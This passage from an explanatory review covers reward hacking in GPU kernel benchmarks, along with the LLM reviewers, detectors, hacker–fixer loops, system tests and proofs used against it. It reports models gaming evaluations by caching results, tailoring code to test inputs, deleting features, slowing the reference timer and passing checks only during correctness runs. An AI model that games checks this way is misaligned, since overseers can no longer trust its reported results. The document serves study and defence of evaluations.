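| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The two models agreed on 411 kernels, or 91%, but they would have agreed on about 89% if they had flagged their 40 and 14 kernels at random. Their agreement that six kernels were suspicious is more informative, since chance would produce only one or two such matches.

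Four of the six were the shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues confirmed, and the other two were the kernels with fixed loop lengths, which they accepted. The instructions made those two false alarms likely, because the reviewers had to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not only for the tested shapes, although the benchmark doesn't require this.

Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from PyTorch in unusual cases. For instance, some use a maximum function that ignores NaNs, whereas PyTorch's returns NaN. Zhang and colleagues call these differences arguable correctness issues rather than intentional exploits. The eight that only Claude flagged are the faulty transposed convolutions. Acting only on kernels that both models flagged therefore catches four of at least 12 faulty kernels, while acting on every flag catches all 12 but means checking 48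 kernels by hand.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Claude wrote that GPT-5.5's cumulative product kernel would leave zeros at the end of a row if the inputs were 1 or larger, but the kernel handles those inputs correctly. GPT-5.5 identified the real fault, which involves only infinities and NaNs. Reviewers should have to supply an input that makes the kernel fail, so that the harness can test their claim.

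The audit also seems to have left out many fast kernels. Zhang and colleagues say the 453 kernels came from five models, but their published success rates imply that any five of the seven models produced at least 509 kernels faster than the baseline, and that all seven together produced about 767.

Language models are better at reviewing code for cheating when the cheating is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code the test answers or edit the test files, and found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Kernel review is harder because a stored constant or a fixed loop length can be either a shortcut or a good optimisation.

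A reviewing model may do better with more context. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the reviewer also gets a report on the fastest runtime the hardware allows. According to the paper, once an agent has gamed one attempt, its later attempts tend to inherit the exploit, so a reviewer who finds a shortcut should also check later versions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* gives its reviewer a list of known hacks and a separate label for unfamiliar ones. Before that review, a static check tests whether the program can reach the submitted kernel.

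### GSO's detector for larger programs

Code review is especially useful for larger programs, where there is often no simple way to calculate the minimum possible runtime. The GSO benchmark asks models to speed up real software projects. A model solves a task if its changes keep the program correct and achieve at least 95% of the speedup from a human expert's version.

Shetty and Jain (2025) added a gaming detector to GSO. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's changes, the model's changes and a short set of criteria for what counts as gaming. GPT-5 classifies each case several times. The detector takes the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a confidence score.

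By this measure, hacks made up an average of 30% of a model's solutions. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the hacks. OpenAI's o3 had one of the highest rates, with hacks that passed the tests making up as much as 30% of its attempts. The models stored the results of earlier calls, tailored code to the test data and deleted features. Many of these hacks were too crude to reach 95% of the expert's speedup, so they inflated GSO's final scores less than the rates alone would imply.

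Repeated voting makes the verdicts more stable but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly flags one legitimate program 30% of the time and another 70%. With a majority vote of five independent verdicts, the chance of a false alarm falls to 16% for the first program but rises to 84% for the second. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it had found. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't show how many hacks the detector missed. They report neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

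### A false alarm from one compiler setting

*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a false alarm in a public challenge run by METR. Participants had to write a fast Triton kernel for a prefix sum (a running total along an array) with a special rule for which numbers to include. Claude then reviewed each submission for reward hacking.

The participant added `num_stages=2`, a Triton setting for overlapping memory reads with computation. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude wrote in its review that the kernel was legitimate and showed no evidence of reward hacking. The system still flagged it as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard.

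The speed wasn't suspicious either. The kernel processed about 423,000 numbers per second, slightly fewer than the participant's baseline of about 430,000. The contradiction between the review and the verdict suggests a software error in the challenge rather than a misjudgement by Claude, although the post doesn't establish the cause. A simple safeguard would be to have a person check any case where the review and the verdict disagree. Participants also need a way to appeal, because honest competitors may otherwise avoid useful settings that have triggered the detector before.

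### KernelGuard in live competitions

Since each check has different weaknesses, evaluators increasingly combine them. KernelGuard, the system that Baslak and colleagues built for GPU programming competitions, has three layers. Static rules written by experts catch known tricks, and a cautious version of the hardware floor catches impossibly short run times. A language model with access to tools then looks for new exploits. Those it identifies with high confidence become new static rules, so the model doesn't have to review later copies.

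Baslak and colleagues report results from three competitions for AMD chips, with 182,798 submissions over 32 days:

| Period | Submissions | Hacked submissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KernelGuard | 141,800 | 4,889 | 3.45% |
| With KernelGuard | 40,998 | 152 | 0.37% |

A ninefold fall is encouraging, especially in competitions whose evaluation code was public. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the participants and their strategies may also have changed. Submissions also aren't independent, since a single agent resubmitting variants of one exploit could account for hundreds of the 4,889. And if the count of hacked submissions depends on KernelGuard's checks, any exploit it can't recognise would make the second rate too low.

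Other developers use different safeguards, several of which Qu and colleagues list in their November 2026 comparison of kernel-writing systems. In a system called AKO, people enforce the rules against hacking, while the developers of CAKE add a rule to its verifier after each kind of failure. CAKE's method resembles KernelGuard's, and neither can have a rule against an exploit until someone or something notices it.

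## Repairing the benchmark: attacks on the checker, tests in real systems and proof

If evaluators patch an exploit only after someone notices it, every earlier score is in doubt. Researchers have tried three broader repairs: using language models to attack the harness in advance, running kernels inside working AI systems, and requiring a formal proof that a kernel computes the right function.

### The hacker–fixer loop

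In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for exploits with three roles. A language model called the hacker tries to earn a high score without solving the task. The fixer, also a language model, studies each successful attack and changes the harness to block it. A solver then attempts the task legitimately, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round or the budget runs out. KernelGuard also turns new exploits into rules, but only after a competitor submits one.

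The hacker in this loop can read the harness code, which helps it find less obvious weaknesses. On one task it slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this method.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on all 100 Level 1 tasks of KernelBench for about a day. Because the tasks share a harness, the fixers pooled their repairs. The final harness for task 1 came entirely from work on 13 other tasks.

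To test that harness, the researchers collected 15 exploit strategies from published reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash that ran the loop, made 133 attempts to carry them out on task 1, a square matrix multiplication. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also made 49 attempts each without hints. An attempt counted as a success if it reached a speedup of at least 12×.

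| Harness for task 1 | Known exploits (Gemini) | Attacks without hints (Gemini) | Attacks without hints (Claude) | Legitimate kernels accepted (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, after a later correction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop's output was useless because it rejected every legitimate kernel too. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as the solver. That program contains no custom CUDA code, so the loop didn't detect that a repair had blocked the standard PyTorch function for compiling such code. After the run, they showed the fixer the rejected kernels and had it relax two defences.

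In the final harness, the relaxation let legitimate kernels pass again without readmitting any of the attacks. But when the researchers applied it to the fifth-round harness, the success rate of Gemini's attacks without hints rose from 0% to 61%. Much of that harness's apparent protection had come from rejecting all custom CUDA code.

The final 0% doesn't show how well new attacks would do, because the attackers wrote their kernels once and the researchers scored those same kernels against every version of the harness. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 49 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%, and a long search would almost certainly find an exploit that common.

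The 12× threshold also misses small false gains, such as the chunked softmax kernel's 1.741×. Zhong and colleagues chose 12× over 10× because a few kernels had reached 10–12× by using TF32, which they considered arguably legitimate. Those speedups suggest that the baseline ran in full 32-bit precision, which the loop did not change.

The loop worked less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. The success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

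### Weaker models against stronger attackers

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October 2026 follow-up, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues separated the effect of isolation from that of the attack-and-repair loop. They first moved the checking code into its own container and the timing into a separate process. GPT-5.6 Terra then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on each of 53 Level 1 tasks.

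Each repair had to pass three checks. A model reviewed whether the repair changed what the task required, every stored legitimate solution had to pass again, and a fresh solver had to succeed without seeing the harness code. These checks address the fault that spoiled the first study. On Terminal Bench, legitimate attempts succeeded 91% of the time with all three checks and 71% with none.

Three stronger models then attacked the KernelBench tasks. An attack counted if it reached 10× and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the attackers, judged it to be a hack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

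| Attacker | Harness code hidden: original | After isolation | After the loop | Harness code visible: original | After isolation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 0% | 0% | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

Before the loop made any repairs, isolation already stopped almost every attack by models that couldn't see the harness code. The loop helped mainly against attackers that could read the code, but these still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts. With three attempts per task, each of them succeeded on at least three quarters of the tasks. Legitimate kernels passed at rates within two percentage points of the original.

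Zhong and colleagues argue that a model in training or evaluation normally can't see the harness code. But KernelBench's harness is public, and a model may have learned the code in training, so for KernelBench the case where the model can see the harness deserves at least as much weight as the case where it can't. Both research groups also plan to release their hardened versions.

One task, which averages a large array, shows how the attacks changed. The first attacks tampered with the reference or its stored answers. After repairs blocked these, the hacker gave correct answers only during the correctness check, and then stored one correct answer to reuse in the timed runs. The fifth repair supplied a new input for every timed run, a defence that human engineers also use against stored results. The next three attacks failed.

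The repairs cost about $234 in model fees, or $4.42 per task, not counting some of the reviewing. That is cheap enough to repeat whenever a stronger model appears. But the loop changes only the harness, not the task descriptions. Returning zeros satisfies the description of Level 2 task 80, so a fixer that blocked that output would reject a correct answer.

### Kernels inside a working system

A second approach is to put the kernel into real software and measure the whole program. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from accepted code changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for serving language models. A language model writes the Triton kernel for each change. The benchmark runs the project's unit tests, then measures the accuracy and speed of a complete AI model that uses the kernel.

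To succeed, a kernel must match the human version on the unit tests, preserve the model's accuracy and reach at least 98% of the human version's speed. Speed includes both the time until the first token (roughly, a word) of a response and the time for each token after that.

On average, five language models from late 2025 and early 2026 passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks but fully succeeded on only 19%. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests preserved the AI model's accuracy, which explains most of the drop.

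A working system exposes several shortcuts that a separate kernel test can miss:

- **Delayed work:** a separate program sends a request and times the complete response. If a kernel moves its work to another stream, the response either arrives later or contains wrong values.
- **Stored answers:** later layers use each output immediately, and the inputs keep changing, so an outdated answer soon damages the response.
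- **Changes to the timer:** the timing program runs in its own process, which the kernel can't modify.

Huang and colleagues support this by explaining the design, not with an experiment in which models tried to cheat. The argument is convincing for hidden work, because a user would have to wait for it too. It is weaker for shortcuts that depend on the inputs, because a kernel that mishandles a certain kind of value will still pass if no request in the test produces that kind of value.

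*FlashInfer-Bench* keeps most of its testing at the level of single kernels but takes the inputs from real use. Its developers served three language models with prompts from real conversations and recorded 1,600 workloads. The baseline is usually the expert library FlashInfer. The benchmark can also insert a generated kernel into a live system, as its developers did with a small normalisation kernel at a batch size of 64:

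| Kernel | Time per call | Time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Gemini's kernel took 43% longer than FlashInfer's, but the request took only 0.5% longer. These figures don't support the developers' conclusion that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system. If kernel time explained the whole difference, each request would have called Gemini's kernel about 1,000 times and GPT-5's about 9,000 times, even though all three tests used the same model. GPT-5's kernel probably caused some other delay. Each figure is also an average of only four requests.

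### From 6.6× to 1.25×

*FastKernels* applies both methods on a larger scale. It has 384 tasks from 47 AI models, and its baselines are the kernels that production software already uses. Five AI agents optimised the operations in 11 of those models. Four of the agents achieved average speedups between 1.6× and 6.6× on individual kernels, depending on the type of task. Inside complete models, no agent averaged more than 1.25×, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

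Most of this fall could have happened even if the kernel speedups were real, because Amdahl's law limits how much a whole model gains from faster kernels. The stronger evidence against testing kernels separately is that only 22 of 110 sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. Where the developers could identify a cause, 86% of the kernels they had to remove either conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on array shapes that the kernel test hadn't included. These are integration failures rather than cheating. In a few cases, though, kernels passed every separate check but ruined the model's output. One image generator, for example, produced only textures.

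The choice of test also changed the ranking. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, on the separate kernels, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models (1.11 against 0.35). Their average speedups in complete models were close (1.13× for KDA and 1.09× for Claude Code), but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six. The score multiplies speedup by average correctness and by the share of models that work, so a broken model lowers the score twice.

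### Cost, noise and blame

System tests take a lot of time to build and run. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 code changes by hand to get their 31 tasks. The agents in *FastKernels* worked for 6,900 hours in total, which is why the developers scored them on only 11 of the 47 models.

Noise can hide small improvements. Speed in RealisticTritonBench varied by about 1% between runs. Outputs vary too, because two correct runs can round differently. *FastKernels* measures this by running the production version twice. If $g$ is roughly the largest difference that this repetition produces and $d$ is the difference for the new kernels, correctness falls from 1 to 0 as $d$ rises from $g$ to 0.5:

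$$C = \frac{0.5 - d}{0.5 - g}$$

A model counts as valid if $C$ averages at least 0.9. A difference of 5% always passes, since $(0.5 - 0.05)/0.5$ is 0.9 even when $g$ is zero. For a language model, $d$ is the share of next-token choices that change, so the new kernels could alter one choice in 20 and still pass. A wrong kernel can therefore pass a test inside a real system if its errors stay within the test's tolerance.

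When a complete model fails and the error message doesn't name the kernel responsible, *FastKernels* searches for it by bisection. It switches off half of the new kernels, checks whether the fault remains, and repeats the process on the half that contains it. This finds a single faulty kernel among 64 in about six runs. It works badly if several kernels each cause a small loss, or if two fail only in combination.

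Huang and colleagues describe a generated kernel that passed its unit tests but lowered a language model's score on school mathematics problems. They attribute the drop to two tiny rounding differences that built up over many layers and thousands of steps. But one of those differences arose because the generated kernel skipped a rounding step to BF16 that the human-written version performed, and skipping it would normally make the result more accurate.

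### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input, which no test can do. It starts with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the output must be. For matrix multiplication, the specification might require each entry to be the dot product of a row and a column. A proof checker accepts the kernel only if it meets the specification for all permitted inputs.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, used Claude models to write kernels with proofs for all 100 Level 1 tasks of KernelBench. The models wrote them in Kuiper, a language that requires proofs and translates the finished program into CUDA. Martínez and Sorensen also found new faults in KernelBench v0.1. One softmax kernel skipped half of its outputs and another stored every output one place too far to the right, yet both passed the test. Neither kernel could be proved correct, however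 small its output values were.

The 100 proofs vary in strength. Some guarantee the exact floating-point result, mostly for simple operations such as ReLU. The paper reports 14 of these in its text but marks 22 in its appendix. The rest, including those for matrix multiplication and softmax, treat the numbers as real numbers with no rounding. They show that the formula is right but put no limit on the rounding error. The one-pass variance formula, which gave GPT-5.5's kernel large errors on rescaled inputs, could be proved correct in this way.

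One of Martínez and Sorensen's own kernels used a method that is correct over the real numbers but failed KernelBench's test with an error of 53.5. It multiplied a matrix by a vector by adding about a million products one after another. They describe the outputs as being around 1, but if the inputs lay between 0 and 1, as in the softmax task, each output would be about 262,000 and the error would be about 0.02%, or twice the tolerance. A more careful summation method passed the test under the same specification.

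*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead proves results about 32-bit floating-point numbers. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and tries the method on 30 KernelBench tasks. The system treats functions such as the exponential as unknown, so a proof applies only if PyTorch and the kernel calculate them identically.

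Requiring exact equality rules out the many fast kernels that add numbers in a different order. Proofs over real numbers are too lenient, since a kernel with large rounding errors can still pass. A proven limit on the error would suit a benchmark better, but Martínez and Sorensen leave that to future research.

Other systems try to verify kernels after a model has written them. According to Martínez and Sorensen, *ProofWright* (2025) proved memory safety for 74% of Level 1 kernels but equivalence to the reference for only 14%. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that can verify convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention.

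*LARK* (November 2026) reported proofs under exact arithmetic for 15 of 17 benchmark kernels and nine of ten kernels from popular serving software. In the tenth, it found a previously unknown data race, a bug in which the result depends on which thread reaches the memory first.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so an incorrect kernel can pass if the specification is flawed. For example, if the specification for ReLU assumed that no input was negative, a kernel that returned its input unchanged would pass. People therefore still have to read specifications, although these are much shorter than the code. Martínez and Sorensen also had to ban early submissions that just called PyTorch, and they left a few technical steps unproved.

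Their specifications contain nothing about running time, and most of the kernels are slower than they could be. A proof of this kind can't show that the timer counted all the work or that the baseline was fair, and it doesn't affect how an evaluator averages the speedups. On a degenerate task such as Level 2 task 83, where the right answer is provably zero, even a kernel that skips the computation and returns zero would be proved correct.

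The three repairs therefore deal with different failures:

| Failure | Hacker–fixer loop | Test in a working system | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate task | no | mostly avoided, because tasks come from real models | no |
| Code that is right only for the test inputs | if the hacker finds it | if real requests include other inputs | yes, for every input in the specification |
| Wrong numbers within the tolerance | if the false speedup is large | if they change the model's output enough | yes for a wrong formula; rounding errors need a floating-point proof |
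| Work that the timer misses | yes, mainly through isolation | yes | no |
| Slow baseline | no | yes, if the baseline is production code | no |
| Misleading average | no | partly, because it measures each model's total time | no |

Isolation is the best place to start, because it stopped nearly all the attacks by models that couldn't see the harness code. System tests are impractical for every candidate in a long search, but they are worth running on a kernel that someone plans to use. Proofs are most useful for kernels that must handle unpredictable inputs, provided that someone also tests the kernels' accuracy and speed.
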